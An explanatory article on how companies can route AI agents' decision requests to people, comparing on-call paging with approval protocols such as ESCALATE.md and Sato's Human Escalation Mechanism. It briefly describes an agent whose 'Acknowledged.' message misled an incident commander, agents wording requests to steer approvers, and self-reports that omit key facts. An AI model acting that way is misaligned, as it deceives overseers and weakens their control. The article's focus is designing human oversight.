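# On-call rotations and severity levels for questions raised by AI agents

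## How on-call works, and how an agent's question differs from an outage

In an on-call arrangement, a named person must stay reachable for a set period and respond when something needs attention. Doctors and the engineers who run online services work this way. In a software company, monitoring programs check the service around the clock. When one of them detects a fault, it sends an alert to the phone of whoever is on call, and if that person does not respond, the alert goes to someone else.

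An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading documents, changing records or running code. Some steps require a judgment that the agent's owners have reserved for a person. The agent then sends a *decision request*, a question that needs a human judgment before the agent goes on, though nothing has broken. These requests give companies a new reason to reach people at odd hours, and a company with an on-call system could send them through it. However, engineers built that system for outages, and several of its parts rely on features of an outage that a question may lack.

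### Rotations, pages and acknowledgments

An *on-call rotation* is a schedule that names who must be reachable at a given time and who takes over next. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, also runs "best effort" rotations, in which an alert goes to a group and no one person has to answer. Under *On-Call Processes and Policies* in GitLab's public staff handbook, these do not count as on-call and carry none of its legal implications. GitLab advises rotation leaders to find at least four people per region, so that each serves one week in four. It also recommends fewer than twelve, since members of a larger group may forget that they are on call or not know what to do when the phone rings.

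Many teams put two people on call at once, a primary and a secondary. The primary takes the alerts. The secondary catches what the primary misses on some teams and does the non-urgent work on others, according to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (Google's name for the work of keeping services running). Two related teams can also act as each other's secondary.

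A *page* is an alert meant to interrupt someone immediately, by phone or app. Teams try to send few of them. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of a later book, states that a page should require immediate human action that the system cannot take itself. The chapter also describes how Evernote, a note-taking company, sorted its alerts into three classes. The top class paged the engineer on call, the middle class sent an email for the next business day, and the bottom class only fed dashboards. After a page, the engineer judged the effect on users and gave the incident a severity from 1 to 3.

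Evernote's two scales correspond to *urgency*, which is how soon an answer must come before it loses its value, and *severity*, which is how much harm follows if people handle the matter badly. In an outage the two tend to rise together, so one scale can often cover both. GitLab, for example, promises customers a reply within 30 minutes at Severity 1, when their server is unusable, and within 4 hours at Severity 2, when it is badly degraded. When nothing is broken, one can be high while the other is low, which makes a question harder to rank.

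An *escalation policy* is the written rule on whom to contact, in what order and after what delay. The ordered list of people is the *escalation chain*. *Escalation Policy Basics*, a manual from the paging software company PagerDuty, describes the usual mechanism. As soon as an incident opens, the software pages the first person, who has until the *acknowledgment deadline*, 30 minutes by default, to press a button. This *acknowledgment* means they have seen the page and taken it on, not that they have fixed or decided anything. If the deadline passes without an acknowledgment, the software pages the next person in the chain, which is called *re-escalation*. An acknowledgment stops the chain and silences further notifications, but the incident stays open until someone resolves it or the underlying alert clears.

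GitLab has two on-call tiers, an arrangement it compares to hospital triage. Automated systems page the first tier of engineers. A person pages the second tier, made up of specialists, after deciding that a problem needs deeper knowledge. A decision request doesn't fit neatly into either tier. Software sends it, as with the first tier, but it needs a particular kind of judgment, as with the second, and no person has yet looked at it to decide whose.

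### GitLab's support chain, minute by minute

When a GitLab customer's server fails and the customer files an emergency report, PagerDuty immediately pages the support engineer on call. GitLab's description of what happens if that engineer doesn't respond has changed over the past two years. The table compares a 2024 copy of GitLab's *On-Call*, the configured levels in its *Escalation policies* (last modified in November 2024), and its support guide (last modified in July 2026).

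| Minutes without acknowledgment | Handbook copy, 2024 | Configured levels, November 2024 | Current guide, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineer on call | Engineer on call | Engineer on call |
| 10 | Support management | Support managers on call | Support manager on call |
| 15 | Everyone on the customer rotation | Support director on call | Senior support managers |
| 20 | | Three named individuals | |
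| 25 | | One further named individual | |

Under GitLab's 2024 handbook, a page still unanswered after 15 minutes goes to the engineer's peers, but the policy configured that November sends it to a director. The current guide also escalates to management, so "page the whole rotation" no longer describes what GitLab does. Peers can fix the server themselves, while managers mostly have to find someone who will. GitLab's *How to be a Support Leader on the Hook (SLOTH)* makes the on-call manager responsible for taking missed pages, finding extra staff and replacing the engineer if necessary. The intervals also fit the 30-minute promise to customers, since senior managers hear of the problem with 15 minutes left.

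If the engineer acknowledges the page at minute 4, the chain stops. Under GitLab's *How to Perform Customer Emergencies Duties*, the engineer then takes ownership of the ticket, checks that the customer's subscription covers emergencies, decides with the support manager whether the problem is an emergency, and writes to the customer. The engineer marks the page "resolved" only after these steps. At GitLab, "resolved" means that a reply has gone out, so the server may still be down for hours. If the customer doesn't reply within 15 minutes, GitLab sends a follow-up. After another 15 minutes without a reply, it closes the call and lowers the ticket's priority.

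If the problem outlasts the shift, the engineer hands it over. GitLab suggests a 30-minute break in the customer call so the outgoing and incoming engineers can go through what the customer is facing, what the team has tried and ruled out, its current theory, the options it hasn't considered, and its assumptions. At Google, the outgoing engineer sends a handoff email, which the incoming engineer reads before starting.

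In November 2024, one pass through GitLab's escalation levels took 30 minutes, and the policy was set to repeat five times, so an unanswered page would have kept notifying people for about three hours. After the last pass, PagerDuty leaves the incident assigned to the last person and stops notifying anyone. People keep complaining about a server that is still down, but an agent's question just waits unless someone has decided in advance what the agent does when nobody answers.

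### Google's norms and the reasons for them

Google's published on-call norms are useful mainly because Google explains the reasoning behind them, so readers can check whether that reasoning holds for another kind of call. Its reliability engineers spend at least half their time on engineering projects, at most 25% on call, and the rest on other operational work. Google protects project time because the projects automate operational work, which keeps the load from growing with the service. The 25% cap also determines team size. If two people are on call at all times and each can serve one week in four, the rotation needs eight engineers. A team split across two sites needs about six at each. Google prefers to split teams where the workload justifies it, because night shifts harm health and engineers in distant time zones can cover each other's nights.

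The norm of two incidents per 12-hour shift is based on an average of six hours per incident, where everything that shares one root cause counts as a single incident. Those six hours include finding the cause, repairing the damage, fixing the bugs and writing a postmortem (a review of what went wrong). O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which also sets out Google's practice, adds a lower bound, saying that if engineers consistently get fewer than one event per shift, keeping them on alert wastes their time. This is slightly at odds with *Being On-Call*, which says a typical day should have no incidents. Neither number transfers directly to decision requests. A question about a payment needs no postmortem and may take ten minutes, so the limit on how many such questions people can answer well needs a different basis.

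Required response times depend on how much downtime a service is allowed. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 13 minutes per quarter, so a single outage exceeds the limit if the engineer takes 15 minutes to reach a laptop. Google therefore typically asks for a response within 5 minutes for user-facing or otherwise time-critical services and within 30 minutes for others.

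Shorter response times restrict the on-call engineer more. Google says that a 5-minute response means staying within arm's reach of a connected laptop and not travelling, while 30 minutes leaves room for a quick errand. Failing backups on a service that has not launched yet can wait for working hours, so they don't restrict the engineer's time off. A team could use the same reasoning to set a deadline for an agent's question, if someone can say what harm an hour of delay would do.

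### Three arrangements that share the name

"On-call for AI" can mean three things, and much of the recent writing is about the two that are not the subject here.

In one arrangement, people are on call for agents that go wrong. tianpan.co's *Who Gets Paged When the Agent Is Wrong* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that on-call assumes engineers can reproduce a failure by rerunning the request, then undo the change that caused it. An agent's failure may happen once, under conditions nobody can recreate, with no change to the code. PagerDuty (2026) uses language models to grade its own agents' output, and an engineer who sees a falling grade knows only that something might be broken. In its worked example, a chat assistant's score for choosing the right tool had dropped below a threshold. The drop was real but minor, and the recommendation was to close the incident and adjust the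 assistant later. PagerDuty doubts that such incidents should always wake a person, since the fix is often a change of prompt or model that nobody will complete in fifteen minutes.

In another arrangement, the agent itself is on call. PagerDuty's *SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access* (2026) announces that customers can add an agent to an escalation policy as a virtual responder, so that it investigates before a person opens the incident. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present Cognition's competing product and report that it handled half of one customer's incidents from start to finish, though this is the vendor's own figure. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, finds that Claude is superb at reading logs but still prone to mistake correlation for cause, so it cannot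 yet replace human judgment.

The concern here is a working agent that sends people questions, which may also be the agent on call. Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, describes such a case in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026): an agent investigates a failing system while the engineer sleeps, writes a fix, and then pages the engineer to review and merge it. The engineer is paged to make a decision, but the cause is still an outage, so most on-call habits still fit. The case also raises the question of how much the approval is worth, because Dhandala's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. The show's hosts reasonably ask what such an engineer would be reviewing at three in the morning.

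### An outage and a decision request compared

In a hypothetical case, an accounts-payable agent, which pays a company's suppliers, holds a $48,000 payment at 02:10 because the supplier's bank details have changed. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the new details, so the agent asks whether to pay. Each hour of delay costs the company $500. In a separate case for comparison, the company's website starts returning errors to every customer at 02:10.

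When the website fails, a monitor can count the errors, and anyone who opens the site can confirm them. In the payment case, every system is working as it should, so nothing shows up on a dashboard and the agent's message is the only sign that a person is needed. The company therefore depends on the agent to recognize when to ask a question and to describe the situation accurately. An engineer who doubts the agent's account has to reconstruct the case from invoices and emails.

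It is also easier to tell when an outage is over. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, from the paging company incident.io, describes a feature that relies on this. If someone acknowledges a page but the alert is still firing after a set interval, the software starts the chain again from the first level. This covers engineers who acknowledge a page and fall back asleep. A decision request has no such alert. The software can check whether an answer has arrived, and could enforce a *decision deadline* (the time by which someone must answer the question itself), but it cannot check whether the answer was right. For example, a company that pays a fraudster may not find out until the real supplier asks where the money is.

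Harm from the outage grows until someone acts, which is why on-call rewards speed. Delaying the payment costs a steady $500 an hour, but releasing it wrongly could lose the whole $48,000 at once, as much as 96 hours of waiting. The responder would cause that loss by saying yes. Answering quickly reduces the cost of delay but may well make the larger loss more likely. Google warns that stress pushes on-call engineers towards quick, habitual responses, and that these can be disastrous even in an outage. An engineer in an outage can often roll back a mistaken change, but a bank transfer to a stranger is harder to undo.

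The payment also needs someone with authority. An engineer on call for the website usually has permission to restart servers and reverse changes, and beyond that needs skill. Outages sometimes need a manager's involvement too. GitLab has managers help tell customers that their problem is not an emergency, and wants engineers to contact a manager before offering a call to a customer whose server has been compromised. In the payment case, the agent mostly lacks authority. The engineer could find out when the bank details changed and who changed them, but would still have no right to release $48,000. Someone in finance has that right, but may not be on any rotation. If the engineer acknowledges the page anyway, it stops escalating before it reaches anyone who can decide.

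Finally, the agent can wait for an answer, whereas a failed website stays down until it is fixed. The payment remains on hold in the meantime, and waiting until 09:00 would cost about $3,400. On GitLab's current timings, an unanswered page would have reached an engineer, a manager and the senior managers by 02:25, when the delay had cost $125. Some decision requests, however, can do as much damage as an outage until someone answers them. For example, an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, and then meets a conflict it cannot resolve, may leave both halves unusable until someone makes a choice.

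## The first view: page people through the existing on-call chain

A company could send the payment agent's question to whoever is already on call, without building anything new. The agent opens an incident, and the question goes through the escalation chain like any other alert.

There is a good case for this. The company already pays someone to be reachable at 02:10, and that person knows what to do when the phone rings. The paging software records whom it contacted and when, which the company will want to know if the $48,000 turns out to have gone to a fraudster. A separate system would need its own staff, and on Google's figures a second round-the-clock rotation takes another eight people. Few companies will find that many to wait for questions from an accounts-payable agent. They are more likely to set up a chat channel and ask people to check it, which works only if people keep checking.

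People can also stop watching the existing chain if it sends too many pages. One reader told Google that their on-call engineer gets about a hundred pages in a typical 24-hour shift, and that many are ignored while the real problems stay hidden. Adding agents' questions to a rotation in that state would hide the questions and make outages harder to spot, so the case for using the existing chain depends on the rotation having room for more pages.

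### Agents that nobody is on call for

tianpan.co's *The On-Call Rotation Your Agent Platform Forgot to Staff* uses an illustrative case to show how an informal arrangement fails. Four engineers build an internal agent that answers questions for 200 employees a day. At first the founding engineer replies to every message about it herself, even at 11pm. Then she gets a promotion and stops checking the channel after 6pm, and nobody has set up a rotation to replace her. When the agent starts giving poor answers to a quarter of its users, the complaints go to the help desk. Its staff have scripts for VPN and laptop problems, but none for an agent that contradicts last quarter's policy document, and they can't see the agent's logs. Sixteen hours pass before an engineer looks. That number is part of the story and not a measurement, but the mechanism is believable: the company budgeted for building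 the agent and forgot about running it.

The post recommends a formal rotation even for a team of four, with a primary and a secondary on one-week shifts. Each engineer would be on call, as primary or secondary, every other week, which is twice the load Google recommends. (The post says each engineer would be primary every other week, but with four people it would be one week in four.) The team can use the doubled load to argue to management for hiring. It should also promise response times in writing, for example 15 minutes for the most serious problems and four business hours for the next level. If the team can't meet those times, it will find out before the first incident that it is too small.

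These complaints are about an agent's wrong answers, whereas a decision request comes from the agent itself. Still, a company with nobody to hear complaints about an agent probably has nobody to answer the agent's questions either. Salesforce, which sells agents, also argues that someone must be accountable for them, but concludes that companies need dedicated roles that most organization charts lack. This is a problem for the first view, because the existing chain was supposed to make new roles unnecessary.

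The help desk in the story was also an existing, staffed channel, and it failed because its staff didn't know what to do with the complaints. On-call engineers may be in a similar position, because their procedures cover outages but not yet much of what agents do. According to tianpan.co's *Your On-Call Rotation Needs an AI-Literacy Prerequisite* (2026), most on-call playbooks have no instructions for faults in a model's behavior. For example, a vendor's unannounced update may make a model refuse more requests or format its output differently while the dashboards for speed and errors look normal.

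### ESCALATE.md, field by field

*ESCALATE.md* (2026) is a convention for writing down when an agent must ask for approval and how it should reach people. A team puts a plain-text file in the agent's code folder. The agent reads it on startup, and engineers and auditors can read it too. The convention allows PagerDuty as a channel, which would put the agent's question into the existing on-call chain. The table applies the template's settings to the $48,000 payment.

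| Field | Template setting | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Production deployments, external messages, financial transactions, data deletion, privilege changes, any cost above $100 | The agent pauses and asks |
| Channels | Email to an operations address (15-minute timeout), Slack channel (10-minute timeout) | Email at 02:10, Slack message at 02:25 |
| Approval limit | 30 minutes | Runs out at 02:40 |
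| On approval | Proceed and log | The agent pays |
| On denial | Halt and log | The agent doesn't pay |
| On timeout | Hand over to KILLSWITCH.md, a companion file for emergency stops | The agent shuts down |

These times apply if the agent tries the channels in order, which the template implies but doesn't state. People answer by replying APPROVE or DENY to the email, reacting to the Slack message with a tick or a cross, or sending a signed message to the agent's API. The log records who answered.

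Email and Slack wouldn't normally wake anyone, so these settings would probably lead to a full shutdown at 02:40, when the delay has cost $250. Any other suppliers due a payment that night would have to wait too. Silence therefore has a harsher effect than a refusal, although a team can set the agent to treat silence as a denial.

The template has no severity levels, so a request to spend $101 on computing time and a request to delete the customer database go through the same channels and wait the same 30 minutes. It also has no ordered list of people to contact. Questions go to an inbox and a chat room, where each member of the group may assume that someone else will answer. There is no field for who may approve a request, so it seems anyone in the Slack channel could release the payment. There is also no way to acknowledge a question, so a finance manager who has seen it and is phoning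 the supplier to check cannot stop the 30-minute timer.

Agentik Safety Framework's *ESCALATE.md Knowledge Centre* explains that the file only defines the policy and the team's own software has to enforce it. If the agent's software ignores the file, the agent can make payments without asking. The convention's website describes it as an open standard but also offers its domain name for sale, so a team should probably treat it as a useful checklist rather than an agreed industry standard.

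The website, last updated in March 2026, also gives an outdated date, August 2026, for when EU law starts to require human oversight of high-risk AI. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including the oversight duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the company's reasons for asking a person are mostly its own rather than legal.

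### Conventions with levels and an order

Other designs supply what ESCALATE.md lacks. Gas Town, software for running many coding agents at once, has three severity levels. A critical escalation sends a person an email and a text message, and a high one sends an email. A medium one only sends a message to the "Mayor", a coordinating agent. If nobody acknowledges an escalation within four hours, Gas Town can raise its severity by one level and send it again, up to twice.

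Gas Town puts the first view into practice. Its reasons for escalating include unclear requirements and design choices, alongside corrupted databases and leaked passwords. As a result, a design question that nobody acknowledges can rise from medium to critical, a level meant for threats to the whole system, even though the question hasn't changed. Gas Town's developers plan a separate "decision" category with its own route, but haven't finished it.

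CorpAI, a small open-source convention, already separates decisions from failures. Unrecoverable failures get the top priority, P1, and decisions that exceed the agent's authority get P2. Requests go first to the agent's direct manager and then up one rank at a time, and only a P1 may skip ranks. The $48,000 question would therefore rank below any unrecoverable failure, however trivial the task, and would take longer to reach someone senior.

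Sharing a chain with agents also makes acknowledgments less reliable. tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) describes an agent that restated an alert in the team's channel and ended its message with "Acknowledged." The incident commander read this on her phone, assumed a colleague was handling it, and went back to sleep. Nobody worked on the incident for 41 minutes. A team could prevent this by accepting acknowledgments only from people on the schedule. Glean, which makes workplace search software, publishes instructions for an on-call assistant with a similar check. Only the person on call or the service's owner can approve what the assistant proposes, and a proposal that nobody approves in time escalates. The existing chain has an advantage here because the rotation already lists who may answer, but this helps only if those people have authority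 over the question.

### PagerDuty's rules for handing over

*Automate or Elevate?* (Jackson, 2025) gives PagerDuty's advice on when an agent that handles outages should hand over to people. PagerDuty sells both the paging software and the agent, so this is a vendor's view, and it is based on examples rather than data. If the agent can't fix a database connection problem within 10 minutes, it should pass it to the database team. If processor usage matches no known pattern, the agent should escalate immediately. It should also escalate any security alert and any incident that affects payment processing.

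A time limit makes sense for a fault because the agent is trying fixes, and ten minutes of failed attempts suggest that it won't succeed. The payment agent has nothing to try and needed a person at 02:10, so waiting until 02:20 would only have delayed the answer.

The rule about unknown patterns fits even less well. A change of bank details before a large payment is a familiar sign of fraud, so the agent would recognize the pattern and, under this rule alone, have no reason to escalate. The question is hard because an honest supplier and a fraudster can produce the same pattern. The rule about payment processing transfers much better because it depends, as ESCALATE.md's triggers do, on what is at stake and not on how the agent's work is going.

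Jackson reserves some judgments for people. In an outage that affects 20% of users, for example, a person should decide whether to announce it, how much to say, whether to pull engineers off a product launch, and which users to restore first. These judgments resemble decision requests, but the sample rules don't cover when the agent should ask about them.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example of a precise rule. Claude is the first responder when Anthropic's system for building and testing code fails, and it follows a written file to decide whether to page the engineer or wait until morning. In the sample rule, it pages the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned deployment. The monitoring system supplies both the error rate and its duration. To write an equivalent rule for the payment, someone would first have to estimate how much harm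 waiting would cause and how much a mistake would cause.

### Attaching the context to the page

The main objection to the first view is that an alert reports a symptom without the context a person needs to make a decision. An engineer who reads that checkout errors have passed 5% knows where to start looking, but one who reads "Approve $48,000?" has almost nothing to go on. *PagerDuty Notifications Can't Handle AI Agent Escalation, Here's Why*, a post from a rival vendor, argues that the person needs the agent's reasoning, a record of the tools it used, and a way to reply in a form the agent can read. tianpan.co's *The Escalation Protocol* (2026) blames the problem on teams that treat escalation as an error for a human to fix. These teams hand a pile of information to whoever is on shift and never design the route back to the agent.

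The page can include much of the missing context. Jackson's sample handover note for a database fault gives, in a few lines, when the errors began, how many users they affect (about 450), what the agent has tried, the current load on the system, and what fixed a similar fault in March. It leaves out raw logs, which the engineer can look up. The virtual responder in PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* can also recommend a workflow and attach its reasoning. For approvals, ESCALATE.md lists the action in plain English, the reason for it, its cost, whether it is reversible, the alternatives the agent considered, and the deadline.

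A page about the payment could follow that list:

> Do you approve a $48,000 payment to an existing supplier? Its bank details changed yesterday after an email, and nobody has confirmed the change by phone. We may not be able to recover the money once it is sent. Waiting costs $500 an hour. The alternative is to hold the payment until finance opens at 09:00.

This is a large improvement. An engineer who knows nothing about finance could read it in half a minute and tell the agent to hold until morning. That may well be the right answer, and the engineer can give it without authority to release money.

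But the engineer still has only the agent's account. If the agent had left out that nobody phoned the supplier, the page would describe an ordinary invoice. Anthropic reports that Claude's analysis of a failure isn't always right the first time and that engineers correct it as they go. They can do this because they know the system and can check Claude's theory against the measurements. An engineer doesn't have that kind of background for judging a supplier's email.

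In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, Bird (2026) expects this problem to reach outages as well. As agents write more of the code and resolve the easy incidents, responders will face only the hard ones, in systems they didn't build and with less practice. Bird takes the argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, and concludes that responders need regular training as well as better context, like pilots' simulator training. A company could train its engineers to handle rare outages, but training them to approve payments makes little sense when it already employs people who do that.

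The reply options also need to change, because the agent can't tell from "acknowledged" or "resolved" whether to pay. ESCALATE.md adds "approve" and "deny", but the best answer here may be "call the supplier on the number we already have, and pay if they confirm", which fits neither.

Attaching context therefore answers the objection best when the on-call engineer is also the right person to decide. With the half-moved customer records, the engineer can inspect both halves, understands the options, and usually has permission to choose one, so a well-written page may be all the company needs. With the payment, the engineer can safely choose to wait, but only someone in finance can approve it. Some designers would rather have a separate system for such questions. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) presents a draft protocol that holds the agent until a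 human decides.

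## The second view: give decisions a process of their own

A page has served its purpose once someone takes on the problem, since a person is then working on it and the software mostly keeps a record. When someone takes on a decision request, the agent is still waiting, and it will keep waiting until it receives an answer in a form it can act on. On the second view, a company that sends the $48,000 question through its paging tool has a way to get someone to take on the question but still needs a way to return a usable answer to the agent.

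*PagerDuty Notifications Can't Handle AI Agent Escalation, Here's Why* describes this as the difference between a one-way alert and a two-way exchange, in which the agent pauses, a person reviews the case, and the reply returns to the agent. The post rejects free-form Slack messages as replies. A language model can read them, but a reply such as "fine, once they've confirmed" would leave the model to decide what counts as confirmation, a judgment the company wanted to keep for a person. The vendor behind the post still advises customers to keep their paging tool for outages.

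When an agent raises a question, the software must also store the unfinished task, perhaps for hours, and resume it where it stopped, even though the invoice, the supplier's record or the company's rules may have changed in the meantime. An outage doesn't create this problem, because an engineer who arrives late finds the server still down.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism and its standing

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism is the fullest specification of such a process. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Submitting a draft does not make it a standard. In June the IETF listed Sato's as an individual submission with no group backing it. The first version is dated 10 May 2026, and version 07, apparently the latest, is dated 5 September. The draft expires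 in March 2027 unless he renews it.

Sato works at MyAuberge, a Japanese company whose booking system appears in his examples. The reference implementation he names is his own system, the Sovereign Object OS, and there seems to be no independent one. The draft is best read as a proposal, and it is useful here because a proposal this detailed must include answers to questions that can be left out of shorter guides.

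His main design choice is to have separate software enforce the agent's pause. This software sits between the agent and the company's records, and every change to a record has to go through it. ESCALATE.md, by contrast, is a text file that relies on the agent's own software to follow it. Under Sato's design, the enforcement software would hold the $48,000 whatever the agent had concluded about the supplier.

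### What starts a request

Sato defines ten triggers. Three apply when a company policy requires a person's judgment, the laws of two countries conflict, or a value crosses a preset threshold. The fourth is the agent's declaration that it needs a person. The fifth applies when the agent is still running after the overall job has failed or someone has suspended or abandoned it. Two more cover evidence of serious harm or lawbreaking in the data the agent handles. The last three apply when the agent's budget is too small for the job, running low, or gone.

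The supplier payment would probably trigger a request through a policy, such as one that requires a person to approve any large payment to recently changed bank details. The policy applies even if the agent is sure the supplier is genuine, so the company depends less on the agent to realize it should ask. When one of these built-in rules triggers a request and the agent has declared no doubt, the software logs the mismatch. After a few months, the company could use the log to find where its agent is overconfident. However, someone has to write each rule in advance, and the company still depends on the agent to ask in cases nobody foresaw.

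### What the agent may do while it waits

Once a request opens, the session enters a pending state, and the software rejects every attempt to change the payment. The agent can still read the payment's record and the log, check how much time remains, and list the actions open to it, so it can plan for either answer.

Sato ties each of the agent's permissions to one object, such as a single payment. A company that gives every payment its own session can keep paying other suppliers while this one waits, whereas ESCALATE.md's template would have shut the agent down at 02:40.

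The software also keeps an open request up to date. If the supplier's fraud score crosses a set limit at 02:25, the software adds this to the existing request and sends the new version to the same person. If someone cancels the job, the software withdraws the request, tells the people it has already contacted, and closes the session. Otherwise, a manager could wake at 03:00 and approve a payment for an order the company had already dropped.

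Freezing the payment means anyone who can trigger requests can block it, so Sato requires a limit on how often one agent session can declare that it needs a person.

### The payment request, written out

The table shows the payment in a simplified, plain-language version of Sato's format. The policy's thresholds, the agent's confidence and the people are invented for the example.

| Part of the request | Content |
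|---|---|
| Trigger | Company policy: a person must approve payments above $10,000 to bank details less than 30 days old |
| Reason for the policy | Operational risk |
| Agent's goal and confidence | Settle a $48,000 invoice from an existing supplier; confidence 0.6 |
| Requested action | Send $48,000 to the new account |
| Current state | On hold since 02:10 |
| Option: hold for finance | The payment waits until 09:00, and the delay costs about $3,400. Reversible |
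| Option: pay after phone confirmation | The payment goes out once finance has recorded a call to the supplier's old number. Not reversible |
| Option: pay now | $48,000 goes to the new account immediately. Not reversible |
| People to ask | Finance manager, then finance director, 30 minutes each |
| Agent's record | Its current trust score and recent trend |
| Signature | Added by the enforcement software, so that recipients can detect tampering |

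Sato sets strict rules for the options because an agent that cannot take an action itself might word its request to steer the person. A request with options must offer between two and five, in random or alphabetical order, and may recommend at most one. Each option must state its consequence in neutral language, so "this action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but adding "unfortunately" is not. The software must check the agent's wording and replace anything slanted with its own text. This check relies on a classifier, and Sato gives no test results for it.

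The format is weaker on evidence. It requires an evidence summary only when the agent has observed a harm or a legal violation. When a policy triggers the request, there is no required field for the facts that the new bank details came by email and that nobody has phoned the supplier. There is no field for the cost of waiting either. The company could put these facts into the option texts, as the table does with the $3,400, or into an optional field for extra data, but it would have to remember to.

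AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's guidance for companies that build agents on its cloud, describes a better approach. Before notifying anyone, the company saves the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences. The reviewer sees all this where they approve or refuse the action, with the key factors first. A reviewer who works by email gets a link that soon expires. If the saved data includes the supplier's original email, the finance manager can read it instead of relying on the agent's summary.

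### The six answers

| Answer | What the software does | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Checks the action against policy and, if it passes, carries it out | Pays the new account |
| Approve with constraints | Does the same, with added conditions and, if wanted, an expiry time | Pays only after a recorded phone call |
| Redirect | Drops the requested action and takes another that the person names | Moves the payment to finance's 09:00 queue |
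| Terminate | Closes the session and revokes the agent's permission; the person must give a safety reason in writing | Ends the agent's work on a payment that looks fraudulent |
| Defer | Keeps the request open and gives the person more time | Lets the manager read the supplier's file |
| Approve with payment | Adds to the agent's own budget | Doesn't apply |

An approval does not override policy. If the fraud team blocks the supplier at 02:40 and the manager approves the payment at 02:45, the software still won't send the payment. Sato separates the manager's judgment of whether an action is sensible from the check on whether the company's rules permit it. This separation is particularly useful when hours pass between a question and its answer.

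The name "Approve with payment" is confusing in this example because it refers to what the agent spends on its own work. In Sato's illustration, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and email it to clients. The job needs 95,000 tokens (the units of text that language model providers charge for), but only 45,000 remain. The research alone would take 40,000. The user can stop after the research, buy more tokens, or wait seven hours for the budget to reset.

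The list doesn't include a plain "no". Sato defines a seventh answer, "deny", but only for two kinds of request that ask a person to clarify or confirm an action beforehand, and a note in the draft leaves open whether "deny" should exist. Because the payment is irreversible, the company could set it up as one of these confirmations. The manager could then deny it, but the answers listed for confirmations don't include "redirect" or "defer". In the policy version she can defer, but to refuse she has to name another action or close the session.

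None of the answers lets her ask a question back, though a finance manager would probably first want to know, "Did the email come from their usual address?" She could redirect the agent to look it up, but that resolves the request, so the agent would have to open a new one to get its decision.

### A constrained approval

At 02:30 the finance manager could reply:

> Approve with constraints. Pay $48,000 to the new account only after someone in finance has recorded a call to the supplier's old number. This approval lapses at 10:00. Reason: the account change came by email and nobody has confirmed it.

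The software checks the payment at once and refuses it, because nobody has recorded a call. Finance phones the supplier at 09:00 and records the confirmation at 09:10. The agent tries again, the check passes, and the money goes out after a seven-hour delay that costs $3,500. If the supplier says it never changed banks, nobody records a confirmation, and the approval lapses at 10:00. The manager has made her decision in the middle of the night without guessing whether the supplier is genuine.

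Sato's software enforces a constraint by adding facts to the policy check, so the constraint works only if the company already has a rule that reads those facts. For the payment, the company needs a rule that checks for a recorded call and a call log that the agent cannot edit. The manager's sentence about phoning the supplier is a note for human readers and would not stop the payment by itself.

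The manager's electronic signature on the approval also doesn't cover the constraints. It covers only the request's identifier, her identity, the type of answer and the time. The enforcement software logs the constraints under its own signature, so an auditor who wants to know what she agreed to has to trust that software.

Constraints suit an expert who knows which part of an action is dangerous. In an example from the June version, Sato describes a network agent that proposes rerouting traffic during congestion. The change would break a service promise to a premium customer and oblige the company to notify a regulator. The duty engineer approves it only for other customers' traffic until someone has filed the notice. That engineer is already on call and knows enough to choose the constraint, so a decision process works well with an ordinary rotation here.

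### Deferring and acknowledging

A manager who wants time to think would acknowledge a page, or defer a request under Sato's protocol. If she acknowledges a page at 02:15 and falls asleep, PagerDuty contacts nobody else, because her acknowledgment has stopped the escalation. The restart feature in incident.io wouldn't help, since the payment question has no alert.

Under Sato's rules, the manager can defer once per request to extend her deadline. She must give a reason and say how much longer she needs, up to the length of her original allowance. If she had 30 minutes from 02:10, she could defer at 02:30 and move her deadline from 02:40 to 03:10. The software reminds her when 20% of the extended time is left. If she hasn't answered by 03:10, the request can go to the director, who has a separate allowance and may also defer once. Together, they can keep the agent waiting for two hours, at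 a cost of $1,000, before the company's rule for silence applies.

Sato's nearest equivalent to an acknowledgment is a prompt to confirm that the person is still there, which appears by default after five minutes without activity. Replying does not extend the person's turn, and three unanswered prompts end it early. This ends the turn of a manager who has fallen asleep, but it might also end the turn of one who is on the phone to the bank and not looking at the app.

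Deferring does not work for long waits. With a 30-minute allowance, the manager cannot defer until finance opens at 09:00, although that may be the right decision. She would have to redirect the payment to a morning queue, which the company must already have set up. A longer allowance would let her defer until morning, but the request would also take longer to reach the director if she slept through it.

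### How working systems pause and resume an agent

Other, much simpler designs implement parts of this process. In AWS's callback pattern, a workflow issues a token (a code that identifies the paused task) at the approval step and pauses. An approval application receives the token and shows the case to a reviewer. When the reviewer decides, the application returns the token with a success or failure message, and the workflow resumes. The application holds the credentials, so reviewers never deal with the workflow system directly.

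Amazon also has two simpler patterns for agents built on Bedrock, its service for running language models. In one, the agent shows the user the function it is about to run and its input values, then waits for a yes or no. In the other, the agent passes the whole call to the company's application, which can change the values before running it. Amazon recommends these patterns when the person using the application is also the approver, and the callback when the reviewers are separate people, as with the supplier payment.

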